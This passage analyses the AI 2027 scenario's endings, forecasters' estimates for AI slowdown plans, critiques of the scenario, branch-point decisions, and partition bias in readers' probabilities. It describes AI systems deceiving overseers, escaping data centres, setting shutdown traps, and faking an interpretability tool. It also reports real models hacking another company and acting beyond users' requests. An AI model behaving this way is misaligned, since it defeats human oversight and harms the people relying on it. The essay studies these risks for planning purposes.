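The contrast between the endings grows if they assume different levels of alignment difficulty. In the example, a slowdown succeeds 90 percent of the time when alignment is easy, and a race succeeds 2 percent of the time when alignment is hard. Comparing those two figures suggests that slowing down raises the chance of success by 88 percentage points, but it raises it by 40 points if alignment is easy and 8 if it is hard. The slowdown ending's optimistic assumptions encourage this mistake, although AI 2027 never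 says how hard alignment is in the race ending.

Slowing down is still the better choice in this example, however likely alignment is to be easy, because it succeeds more often in both the easy and the hard case. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore both vote to slow down while expecting very different results. This might not hold if slowing down often let a rival with a misaligned AI overtake. With the other numbers unchanged, the slowdown's success rate in easy worlds would have to fall from 90 percent to about 31 percent before racing became as good.

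### What the authors expect from each plan

The AI Futures Project has since published Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out, in the same supplement to AI 2040 that gives the odds of each plan being tried. Hamamoto reproduces these estimates. Takeoff here means the period from the first AI that can fully automate coding to the first that could take over the world.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
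|---|---|---|---|
| D: full-speed race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| C: burning the lead, without regulation | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| C+: burning the lead, with regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |

These are one author's medians across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, and they assume that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. Lifland's warning about his precise figures applies here too, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The supplement has no such estimates for Plan S, the shutdown.

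Plans D and C are the closest matches to the race and slowdown endings of AI 2027, respectively. If Lifland's estimates are right, AI 2027 shows the more likely result of racing but the less likely result of slowing down. He puts the chance that a race ends in an AI takeover, as in the race ending, at 75 percent. Burning the lead lowers that chance by 15 points to 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, as in the slowdown ending.

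Plan C+ may match the slowdown ending better, but using it instead would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover only to 45 percent.

Lifland and his AI 2040 coauthors disagree widely about how dangerous each course is. According to Hamamoto, their estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D range from 10 percent for Kokotajlo to 55 percent for Greenblatt. For Plan C, Kokotajlo and Larsen put the risk of takeover at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. So Greenblatt thinks a race is more likely than not to end without a takeover, and Kokotajlo and Larsen think a brief slowdown is likely to end in one, but AI 2027 includes neither ending.

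Yet Kokotajlo and Greenblatt seem to agree fairly well on how much a brief slowdown helps. Moving from Plan D to Plan C raises Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover from 10 to about 30 percent, and Greenblatt's from 55 to about 80. These gains of about 20 and 25 points are rough, since the figures for the two plans come from different parts of AI 2040 and may rest on different assumptions. But the gains are similar even though the starting estimates are far apart, which suggests that the two mostly disagree about how hard the problem is.

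The larger gain comes from having extra years to work on safety. Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than under Plan D. Plan A provides a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Even so, the chance of avoiding takeover doesn't quite triple, presumably because Lifland thinks some of the problem might remain unsolved even with that much effort, or that a deal could fail for other reasons.

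Earlier estimates in Greenblatt (2025) were more hopeful about the best case. Greenblatt compared five plans, from a Plan A with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work to a Plan E with almost no dedicated effort. The estimated risk of an AI takeover ranged from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. AI 2040 gives a risk of 19 to 30 percent for its own Plan A, depending on the author. The two Plan As differ in their details, which may explain part of the gap.

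AI 2040 reuses the two endings of AI 2027 for the plans closest to them. In its Plan C story, talks with China fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies persuade the President that they can spend a fifth of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China. Hamamoto reports that AI 2040 then sends readers to the slowdown ending of AI 2027 for the rest of the story. Readers of the Plan D story go to the race ending. Readers who follow these directions see Plan C succeed, though the authors call it a bad plan and Lifland expects it to fail more often than not.

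### A race that people survive

One way for people to survive a race is for the suspect AI to be trustworthy after all. Readers of AI 2027 know that it isn't, but OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm from its probes is false. If they were all false, the same meetings and memo could lead to an ending in which the chief executive's compromise looked wise and the worried researchers seemed to have nearly given away the American lead for nothing. That ending might still be bad, because whoever commanded the AI could use it to seize power.

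Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people might also survive a race against an AI that really is hostile. He objects that the leading AI in the race ending gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are today. Yet the same ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with the technology to upload a human mind to a computer. He thinks people who can do all that should also be much harder to kill.

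Buterin's main example is the biological attack of 2030. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection within hours by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, which he reckons is enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would make it difficult for a new one to spread undetected. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

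He doesn't expect a clean victory for humanity. An AI war fought with biological weapons would still be extremely dangerous, and these defences wouldn't stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). But he thinks an AI that already has a powerful position to lose might not attack if there were a good chance the attack would partly fail.

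Buterin himself says these defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must be in charge of physical security. The AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way and is more hopeful about the other two. Developers with very capable AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 supposes. People could protect themselves against persuasion with their own loyal AIs, which would check what other AIs tell them. If time is short, it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few programmers to have them.

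In the race ending, all three conditions fail well before the attack. By then AIs have won over the government, the military and most of the public, and the second-strongest AI, which Buterin wants to have install the filters, has already made its bargain with the strongest. Better air filters in 2030 wouldn't save anyone in that story. A convincing ending of this kind would have to depart from AI 2027 much earlier and include other capable AIs that are loyal to people, or at least weak enough for people to control.

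A fast takeoff would also weaken Buterin's argument. He imagines a very persuasive AI facing a person helped by an AI that is only slightly less intelligent, but in a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's, even an AI one month behind would probably be much less intelligent. He expects AI to arrive later than it does in AI 2027, and acknowledges that his arguments become more compelling the later it arrives.

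I think Buterin's argument is a stronger case for doubting extinction than for racing, and he doesn't recommend racing. He considers superintelligence in ten years less risky than in three, and warns that building up one dominant AI could leave nobody able to resist if it goes wrong. Better defences would also help after a slowdown. Suppose they add 18 points to the chance of success in the hard worlds of the invented example. The advantage of slowing down stays at 18 points if they help equally after either vote, but shrinks to about 5 if they help only after a vote to race.

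### A slowdown that fails

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds only the race ending realistic. Speaking only for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the AI 2027 team didn't mean it to be realistic, but guesses that he considers it even less realistic than they do.

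He first doubts that Agent-4 would wait passively, because it would have read AI 2027 and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to break out of its data centres beforehand and set traps that would go off if anyone tried to shut it down. After a shutdown over misalignment, it might campaign to be recognised as a person, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might agree to host it in exchange for its help.

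Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape before the vote. As long as it looks aligned, OpenBrain will trust it with more and more, including the design of Agent-5, so escaping would risk a great deal for little gain. That reason disappears once the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory but leaves Agent-4, which had been handling the company's cybersecurity, running while researchers investigate its lies. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 sticks closely to its assigned tasks under increased monitoring. The scenario would need very little rewriting to have it escape during those weeks instead.

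Harms also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would understand the problem. He thinks people who have spent their careers managing other people will want better oversight, when they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. This view is tentative, because leaders with an engineering background might have more influence than he expects.

He is more pessimistic about coordination. A country that stopped and went back to an older model would quickly fall behind. If both countries stopped, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries, and he expects both governments would cheat through secret research. He also doubts that American politics would stay calm through an election year with so much at stake. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

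The slowdown could also fail for purely technical reasons. OpenBrain knows that Safer-1 is misaligned and relies on being able to read its reasoning. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains that AIs do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding, because hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it alone. People read the AIs' reports, argue about them and look for a safe way forward. OpenBrain therefore depends on research by an AI it doesn't trust to build a trustworthy one.

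This works only if Safer-1's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning. OpenBrain avoids training the written reasoning to look nice, and Harms agrees with this. But he warns that choosing among AIs by how safe they seem has a similar effect. Developers may select the ones best at seeming safe and lose the warning signs they were relying on. Such a failure would be hard to write as an exciting branch because for months it would look exactly like the slowdown ending. The researchers would read sensible reports, approve Safer-2, and discover the problem too late.

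Everyone could also behave well and still run out of time, because the slowdown ending allows only a few months for solving alignment. If the work took two years, Safer-1 would remain under control but unfit to design its successor, while DeepCent continued developing its own AI.

These objections make a short slowdown seem less likely to succeed, but they don't justify racing. Harms objects to how easily a slowdown of a few months succeeds in the story, but he calls slowing down and working together urgent. He thinks that if the world somehow reaches 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or suffering some other huge disaster, it will probably be safe.

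### What a success story can teach

The obvious reply to Harms is that a story about how things could go well has to end well. An ending in which OpenBrain slows down and fails might be more probable, but it wouldn't serve that purpose. The authors chose success in advance, but they still had to work out what would lead to it.

The AI Futures Project calls this exercise scenario scrutiny and thinks it is valuable in itself. On the front page of AI 2040, it argues that people who try to write a detailed, plausible story in which their policy succeeds usually discover that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has worse side effects. Larsen makes the same point in *Plan A* (2026), a blog post about further work, and asks for more such stories about other people's proposals. A plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it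 concretely.

The slowdown ending does turn up a useful list of things that had to go right:

- Researchers noticed that something was wrong while they could still act on it.
- OpenBrain could cut the links between Agent-4's copies without having to stop using it at once.
- The company had kept frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, which researchers could question separately and catch in contradictions.
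- Several dozen outside experts joined within weeks, multiplying the project's alignment expertise by five.
- A model that reasoned in readable English was still capable enough to do the research.
- The government could protect OpenBrain's lead while the company rebuilt.

A real company could arrange some of these in advance. It could make its models communicate in language people can read, store frozen copies of them, and vet outside experts before it needs them. These steps don't depend on the slowdown ending being likely. Research is needed to establish whether a model that communicates in readable language can be nearly as capable as one that doesn't, and a company that waited until a crisis to find out would be taking a large risk.

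However, a single success can't show which of these conditions were essential. OpenBrain might have succeeded even without the outside experts. To find out, someone would have to change one condition at a time and work through the story again. If Safer-1 made research only five times faster instead of 20, for instance, OpenBrain might have to choose between falling behind DeepCent and bringing back Agent-4.

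AI 2040 states its favourable assumption more openly than AI 2027 does. Readers know that Plan A assumes America acts wisely, so they can ask what happens if it makes a mistake. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 depends partly on the luck that the alignment problem is solvable, which better decisions by the committee couldn't guarantee.

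## Whether the branch point is one decision or many

AI 2027 splits at a single vote in an October 2027 meeting, but the characters also make important decisions for more than a year before it and for months after it, and several of these could have changed whether people survive. If the vote is decisive, the priority for anyone using the scenario to plan is to get the right people and evidence into that meeting. If it isn't, some earlier or later decisions may be easier to get right.

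### Decisions before the vote

In early 2026, OpenBrain protects its models only about as well as a typical fast-growing technology company would. Its security staff are capable, but Kokotajlo and colleagues note in a footnote that they mostly can't introduce measures that would slow research. OpenBrain improves its defences over the following year, but not enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing Agent-2 in February 2027. That month, the President receives a White House memo with options up to full nationalisation of the company. He defers to advisers from the technology industry, who oppose nationalisation, and only adds some security requirements, which come too late.

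The theft limits what the committee can do eight months later. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027, partly because it has Agent-2. A committee with a six-month lead could have investigated Agent-4 for much longer before DeepCent caught up. Better security in 2026 might have done as much as the vote to bring about the good ending, without anyone having to agree that Agent-4 was dangerous.

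In March 2027, OpenBrain accepts unreadable reasoning in Agent-3 to make it more capable. In the slowdown ending, the company reverses that decision by building Safer-1 on Agent-2's early training, without the unreadable reasoning. If OpenBrain had never adopted unreadable reasoning, researchers might have been able to read Agent-4's plans in September instead of inferring them from ambiguous tests.

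Other decisions leave fewer people able to challenge the company. In May, new security clearances push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might leak. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external use as deployment, so the British never see the newest ones.

By September, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4. In Lifland's summary for AXRP, the company decides to keep going, and someone then quits and leaks the team's memo. So OpenBrain has already chosen once, in private, to race. It has to reconsider largely because of the leak, which happens in both endings.

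In each ending, the United States also gets three chances to pause jointly with China, all separate from the committee's vote. Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere in August 2027. In October, before the vote, China joins European and other governments in demanding a pause. The third chance depends on the ending. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in November, and the President turns them down. In the slowdown ending, China wants a mutual slowdown in December, but the two governments can't agree on one.

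### What the committee decides

The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so two of the ten members have to change sides to turn one ending into the other. Public pressure and fear of misalignment sway the committee in the slowdown ending, but in the race ending the public is just as angry before the vote and the members have heard the same warnings. The story doesn't explain why two more members find these reasons convincing in the slowdown ending.

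The website's "Choose Your Ending" gives readers two options, but the committee hears at least three proposals: stop all internal use of Agent-4, continue as before, or adopt the chief executive's compromise. In the race ending, which is close to the compromise, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, edits the document that sets out how Agent-4 should behave, and retrains it a little.

In the slowdown ending, the committee rejects the compromise, but it doesn't give the researchers what they asked for either, because Agent-4 keeps running. Soon after the vote, Agent-4 is running with some new safeguards in both endings, and the main difference is that its copies can no longer share a memory in the slowdown ending. If the investigation that followed had found nothing, the same committee could have returned to full speed within weeks.

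### What has to follow a vote to slow down

The slowdown ending depends on a long series of further decisions.

| Date | Decision | What made it possible, or what people chose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Lock the memory that Agent-4's copies share | The members who want to race are still influential but don't prevent it |
| October 2027 | Bring in outside researchers | OpenBrain vets several dozen of them quickly and admits them to a secret project |
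| October 2027 | Shut Agent-4 down | Researchers first catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies |
| October 2027 | Build Safer-1 | OpenBrain puts the most resources into readable reasoning, out of dozens of research agendas |
| November 2027 | Merge rivals' computing power, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent | Rival chief executives agree not to sue, in return for a place in the project |
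| November 2027 | Share control of the AIs within the committee | Nobody tries to seize them first |
| December 2027 | Respond to China | The options are to do nothing, go to war, pause, merge the two projects or set up an international regulator, and the result is nothing |
| February 2028 | Race China for victory or make a deal | The President chooses victory |
| April 2028 | Continue to more capable AIs or wait | OpenBrain continues |

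Many of these decisions could have gone differently after the same vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that taking computing power from unwilling companies would be extremely difficult politically and legally, so the merger might have failed if the rival chief executives had resisted. OpenBrain also has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, because research has become too fast for people to manage alone, and bets that it can keep Agent-4 under control.

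Some of the people now in charge fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and partly because the AIs' reasoning is readable, which makes it harder to hide an AI's secret loyalty to one person. The committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AIs' official goals, and lets every member read the others' conversations with the AIs. Without these rules, one person might have taken control of AI from the rest, even if people had kept control of it until then.

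The decision in April 2028 closely resembles the one in October 2027. Researchers again disagree about whether an AI is aligned, some of them want more time, and DeepCent is close behind. AIs have written most of the safety case, the formal argument that the new model is safe. This time OpenBrain continues at full speed, and the AI turns out to be aligned. The slowdown ending therefore includes a successful decision to race despite serious doubts. Readers who remember only the October vote may conclude that developers should slow down when in doubt, but OpenBrain does so only once.

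### The odds of a whole sequence

A slowdown that needs several later decisions to go right is less likely to succeed than any one of them. Suppose it needs the first six in the table, and that each has an 80 percent chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that all six go right is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The 80 percent figure is invented, and the result is fairly sensitive to it. Each of the six would need about an 89 percent chance for the overall chance of getting through them all to be even, and more than 98 percent for it to reach 90 percent.

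These decisions are unlikely to be independent, because many of the same people make them. Suppose half of all possible committees are competent and get each one right 95 percent of the time, while the other half manage only 65 percent. The average is still 80 percent for each decision, but the chance of getting all six right rises to about 41 percent:

0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41

If the six always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 80 percent.

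Calculations like this can easily be too pessimistic. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so forecasters should raise his chances at the later ones. The same could be true of a committee that handles its first few weeks well.

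A list of necessary steps also tends to leave out other ways of succeeding. If OpenBrain could still succeed after failing at any one of the six steps, its chance would rise from 26 to about 66 percent, even if the steps were independent. For instance, it might not need the outside researchers if its own staff were good enough.

Lifland's estimate that burning the lead avoids an AI takeover 40 percent of the time is for the whole plan, so it should already account for mistakes along the way. Multiplying it by these figures would probably count those mistakes twice.

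The race ending also contains later decisions, which give people more chances to stop. After the vote, OpenBrain debates whether to start using Agent-5, the committee decides whether to give it more autonomy, and the President considers China's offer of a pause. If people had a 20 percent chance of stopping at each decision, independently of the others, they would stop at least once about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). On these numbers, a vote to race would be a serious mistake, but people would have a roughly even chance of correcting it.

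### What OpenAI decided in 2026

In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that most people they had spoken to at leading AI companies didn't think they would need to slow down at all. OpenAI has since slowed down several times, with models less capable than Agent-4.

One of these pauses followed an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, including by monitoring its AI agents more closely and better isolating its test environments.

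In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) explains that Astra triggered these requirements under OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework, which calls for extra safeguards when a model creates new risks of severe harm. OpenAI had rated earlier models only "High".

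Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow when OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work. Days earlier, Anthropic had again defended its safeguards as strong enough to continue at its usual pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's delay was short. It released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out critical abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

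Later that month, OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, OpenAI shelved the model because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

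OpenAI presented all of these decisions as its own, whereas the fictional committee includes government officials. Each decision affected one model or a few weeks of work, and OpenAI was soon training or releasing models again. Together, the decisions look like those of a company adjusting its speed as new evidence comes in, without having to choose once and for all between racing and slowing down.

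But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision about release, while the committee in AI 2027 votes on whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 internally. A company that withholds a model from the public can still race by using it for research, and in AI 2027 most of the danger comes from this internal use. In January 2027, for example, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing its dangers, but uses it to speed up research.

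In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes a procedure closer to the committee's question, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone uses it inside the company. Explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain similarly told reporters that the company wanted development to be safe both internally and after release.

In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The dispute is about whether to train, use and release a model. A company could decide each of these separately,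 but the vote in AI 2027 covers only internal use.

### The case for a single turning point

OpenAI could keep changing its mind in 2026 because none of its models could stop it. In the race ending, that is no longer true a few months after the vote. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes in late 2027 or at the end of that year. In the narration, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. They survive until 2030, but on this view nothing they decide in between makes any difference.

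People could probably still shut Agent-5 down in December if they tried, which is why it doesn't attempt an open coup. They see no reason to try, because Agent-5 controls the information they get and keeps out any evidence that would make the committee stop. It has built a fake tool for examining an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

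This makes the later chances to stop much worse than the October vote, when researchers still had evidence that Agent-4 had failed to hide. If Agent-5's influence cut the chance of stopping at each of the three later decisions from 20 percent to 2 percent, the overall chance of stopping would fall from about 49 percent to about 6 percent. The vote would then be close to final, even though people went on making decisions for another two years.

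However, this argument applies only to a vote to race. A committee that slows down in October can speed up again in November, but one that races has only until about the end of December to change its mind. Slowing down leaves more time to learn whether Agent-4 is dangerous, which is a good reason to do it even for someone who doubts that a slowdown will succeed.

The argument is weaker if slowing down also has consequences that are hard to reverse, such as letting DeepCent's misaligned AI reach its own point of no return first.

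Lifland also told AXRP about a moment of lock-in, when one actor or a small group can take over the world if it wants to. He said there might be a great many AIs afterwards, but "it all flowed through this one choice". He called this a simplification and thought it made most sense if takeoff is fast. This choice is different from the committee's vote, which helps decide whether people or AIs end up in control. Lifland was talking about what those in control then choose to do. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the main power struggle within the committee most likely takes place in 2028. The slowdown ending therefore has a second turning point, not shown to readers, that decides whether democracy survives.

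### Planning for more than one decision

Late 2027 fits what political scientists call a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, defines this as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period must be short compared with the effects that follow, but it can contain many decisions. In the race ending, it lasts from about September 2027, when researchers catch Agent-4, to the end of December. The vote is the most important event in those four months, but other events also matter.

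Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) add the idea of critical antecedents, which are earlier conditions that combine with what happens during a juncture to produce lasting differences. The theft of Agent-2 is a good example because it makes slowing down much riskier without determining how the committee votes.

Scholars usually identify critical junctures after the fact, and people living through one may not know how long they have. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty, and applied it to water management in the Netherlands. Planners list the actions they could take and work out when each would stop being good enough. A higher dyke, for instance, might be sufficient until the sea rises by a certain amount. They then draw something like a metro map, which shows where they could switch from one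 action to another, and decide in advance which measurements should trigger a switch.

A simple plan of this kind for OpenBrain might include these rules:

- If probes keep finding thoughts about deception during unrelated work, cut the links between the AI's copies.
- If isolated copies contradict one another about their research, shut the AI down.
- If people can't follow an AI's reasoning, don't let it design its successor.
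- If a rival comes within three months, open talks on a joint pause before deciding whether to speed up.

OpenBrain takes the first two of these steps in the slowdown ending, but it has to improvise them after a leak and a close vote. With rules agreed in advance, the safety team would not have needed to win an argument in September against managers who were worried about China. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works partly this way, because the company committed to stricter safeguards before it knew which model would require them. AI 2040 adds more options at a single date, in 2029, but this doesn't give the same guidance as a pathway, which also specifies when people should change course.

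The method only works if planners can see the trigger and still have time to act, and AI could make both difficult. Agent-5 tampers with the instruments that measure it, a problem that planners monitoring the sea don't face. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had hacked another company, and with Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. OpenBrain would therefore need triggers based on early signs of trouble. The switch to unreadable reasoning in March 2027 would be a good trigger, because everyone at the company could see it happening and no AI was yet capable enough to hide it.

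## What probabilities readers take from two branches

Anyone who uses AI 2027 to plan needs some idea of how likely each ending is. AI 2027 introduces the two endings without giving odds for either. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the race ending was more likely, so readers who assume the two are about equally likely will have a different view from theirs.

Lifland told AXRP that the story comes with numerical forecasts, in a panel beside the text and in separate supplements. The ones he described cover computing power, the AIs' goals, and the timing and speed of progress, but not the committee's vote. When Filan asked why there were two endings, Lifland didn't give a probability for either.

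The closest published figures are the odds that the AI 2040 team gave its plans in 2026. If the only options were racing at full speed and burning the lead without regulation, those odds would imply a 56 to 83 percent chance of the race, depending on the author. The conversion is rough because the team gave those odds for a different scenario.

"The chance of the race ending" can also mean several things. It could be the chance that the committee votes to race, the chance that AI kills almost everyone after such a vote, or the chance that both happen. In the examples below, it means the chance that the committee votes to race if the story reaches the vote.

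### Partition dependence

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probability judgements to shift with the number of categories they are shown. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested it with pairs of questions that mean the same thing. They asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day.

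People who know nothing about next week's weather may start from an equal split, which psychologists call an ignorance prior. That gives 1/2 for the first question and 1/7 for the second. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's answers leaned towards whichever equal split the wording suggested.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, set out the details of four of the original studies:

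- In the first, 94 people answered questions about the weather, a lacrosse league and share prices. Among those who saw the many-option wording, 49 percent of answers matched its equal split, compared with 19 percent among those who saw the yes-or-no wording.
- In the second, 42 people estimated the chance that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. The yes-or-no wording produced an average of 61 percent and the seven-day wording 72 percent. More options raised the estimate here, because five of the seven days are weekdays.
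- In the third, 73 people judged whether a job applicant would get an offer after reading part of a recommendation letter. The median answer was 40 percent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 percent with the many-option one.
- In the fourth, 144 people chose between a safe option and a riskier bet on a company's shares. With the yes-or-no wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent with the other.

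The job question is the most relevant to AI 2027 because its participants had some evidence, as readers do by the time they reach the vote. The participants' answers still varied with the wording.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five more studies and found the same effect for separate events and for quantities that vary continuously. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts, who help others make such estimates for a living, were susceptible.

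### A model of the effect

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes people's stated probabilities as a mixture of the support they see for an event and a belief that all the listed options are equally likely. A simple version is:

stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here n is the number of options, and "own estimate" is the probability the person would give if the list had no effect. The weight w runs from 0, where the list has no effect, to 1, where the person divides the probability equally among the options.

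Suppose a reader would put the race ending at 80 percent, and w is 0.4. With two branches, the reader says 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68 percent. With five branches, only one of which is the race, the reader says 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56 percent. Readers who start from other estimates move differently:

| Reader's own estimate for the race ending | Stated with two branches | Stated with five branches |
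|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 11% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 95% | 77% | 65% |

Two branches therefore make a sceptic more worried about the race ending and a pessimist less worried. If most readers of AI 2027 start out thinking its race ending is far-fetched, the two branches probably raise their estimate of how likely it is, even though they lower the estimate of someone who agrees with the authors.

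The pull could also correct another mistake. If the race ending is so gripping that a reader who should say 80 percent is inclined to say 95, seeing two branches brings the answer back to 77. That gives some support to Lifland's worry that a single ending would make the team look too confident, although the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

Adding branches doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. The size of the error is w × (1/n − own estimate), so it is smallest when the equal split is close to the reader's own estimate. For the reader at 80 percent, going from two branches to five doubles the error from 12 points to 24.

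The reader's estimate also depends on how the writer divides the branches. Suppose three of the five endings begin with a vote to race: one in which AI kills almost everyone, one in which people survive and one that leads to war. The equal split then gives racing 3/5 instead of 1/5, and the same reader puts the total chance of racing at 72 percent. A writer could move the reader from 56 to 72 percent by splitting one branch into several and merging others, without offering new evidence about the vote.

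Under the model, a second ending might also change the estimate for the race ending less than one would expect. Someone who reads only the race ending may still divide the future into this story and everything else, and so lean towards 1/2 anyway. The second ending would then mainly change what fills the other half, because readers would have the slowdown ending to put there instead of having to imagine what else could happen.

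### Why the pull may be stronger with more branches

The formula treats w as fixed, but *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* suggests that it varies. In this model, people begin with some equal weight on each option, then estimate a probability by calling examples to mind. The fewer examples they have, the more the equal weights matter. This fits the finding that people who know less are more affected by the list.

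In a simple version, a reader starts by counting one future for each branch, then imagines more futures and counts how many contain a race. Suppose the reader imagines five futures and four contain a race. With two branches, the estimated probability of a race is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 71 percent. With five branches, it is (4 + 1) / (5 + 5), or 50 percent. Each extra branch adds another starting future, so an equal split among the branches has more weight in the estimate as the list gets longer.

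A better-informed reader who imagines 20 futures, 16 of them with a race, would put the probability of a race at 77 percent when the scenario has two branches and 68 percent when it has five. This reader imagines the same proportion of races as the less-informed reader, but the number of branches changes their estimate less.

### How well the finding holds up

Ding and Feldman repeated the four studies with 603 Americans recruited online, more than four times as many as in any of the original studies. They found effects in the expected direction in three of the four, though most were smaller than in the originals, and called the replication mostly successful. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed.

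Their averages give an estimate of w. In the job question, the yes-or-no group's average was about 12 points higher, and the equal split was 40 points higher (50 percent instead of 10). Dividing 12 by 40 gives a weight of about 0.3. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have held the same views and that everyone divided up the possibilities as the wording suggested.

| Question | Average, yes-or-no wording | Average, many-option wording | Implied w |
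|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day is Sunday | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| A given team wins a lacrosse scoring title | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's shares rise most | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
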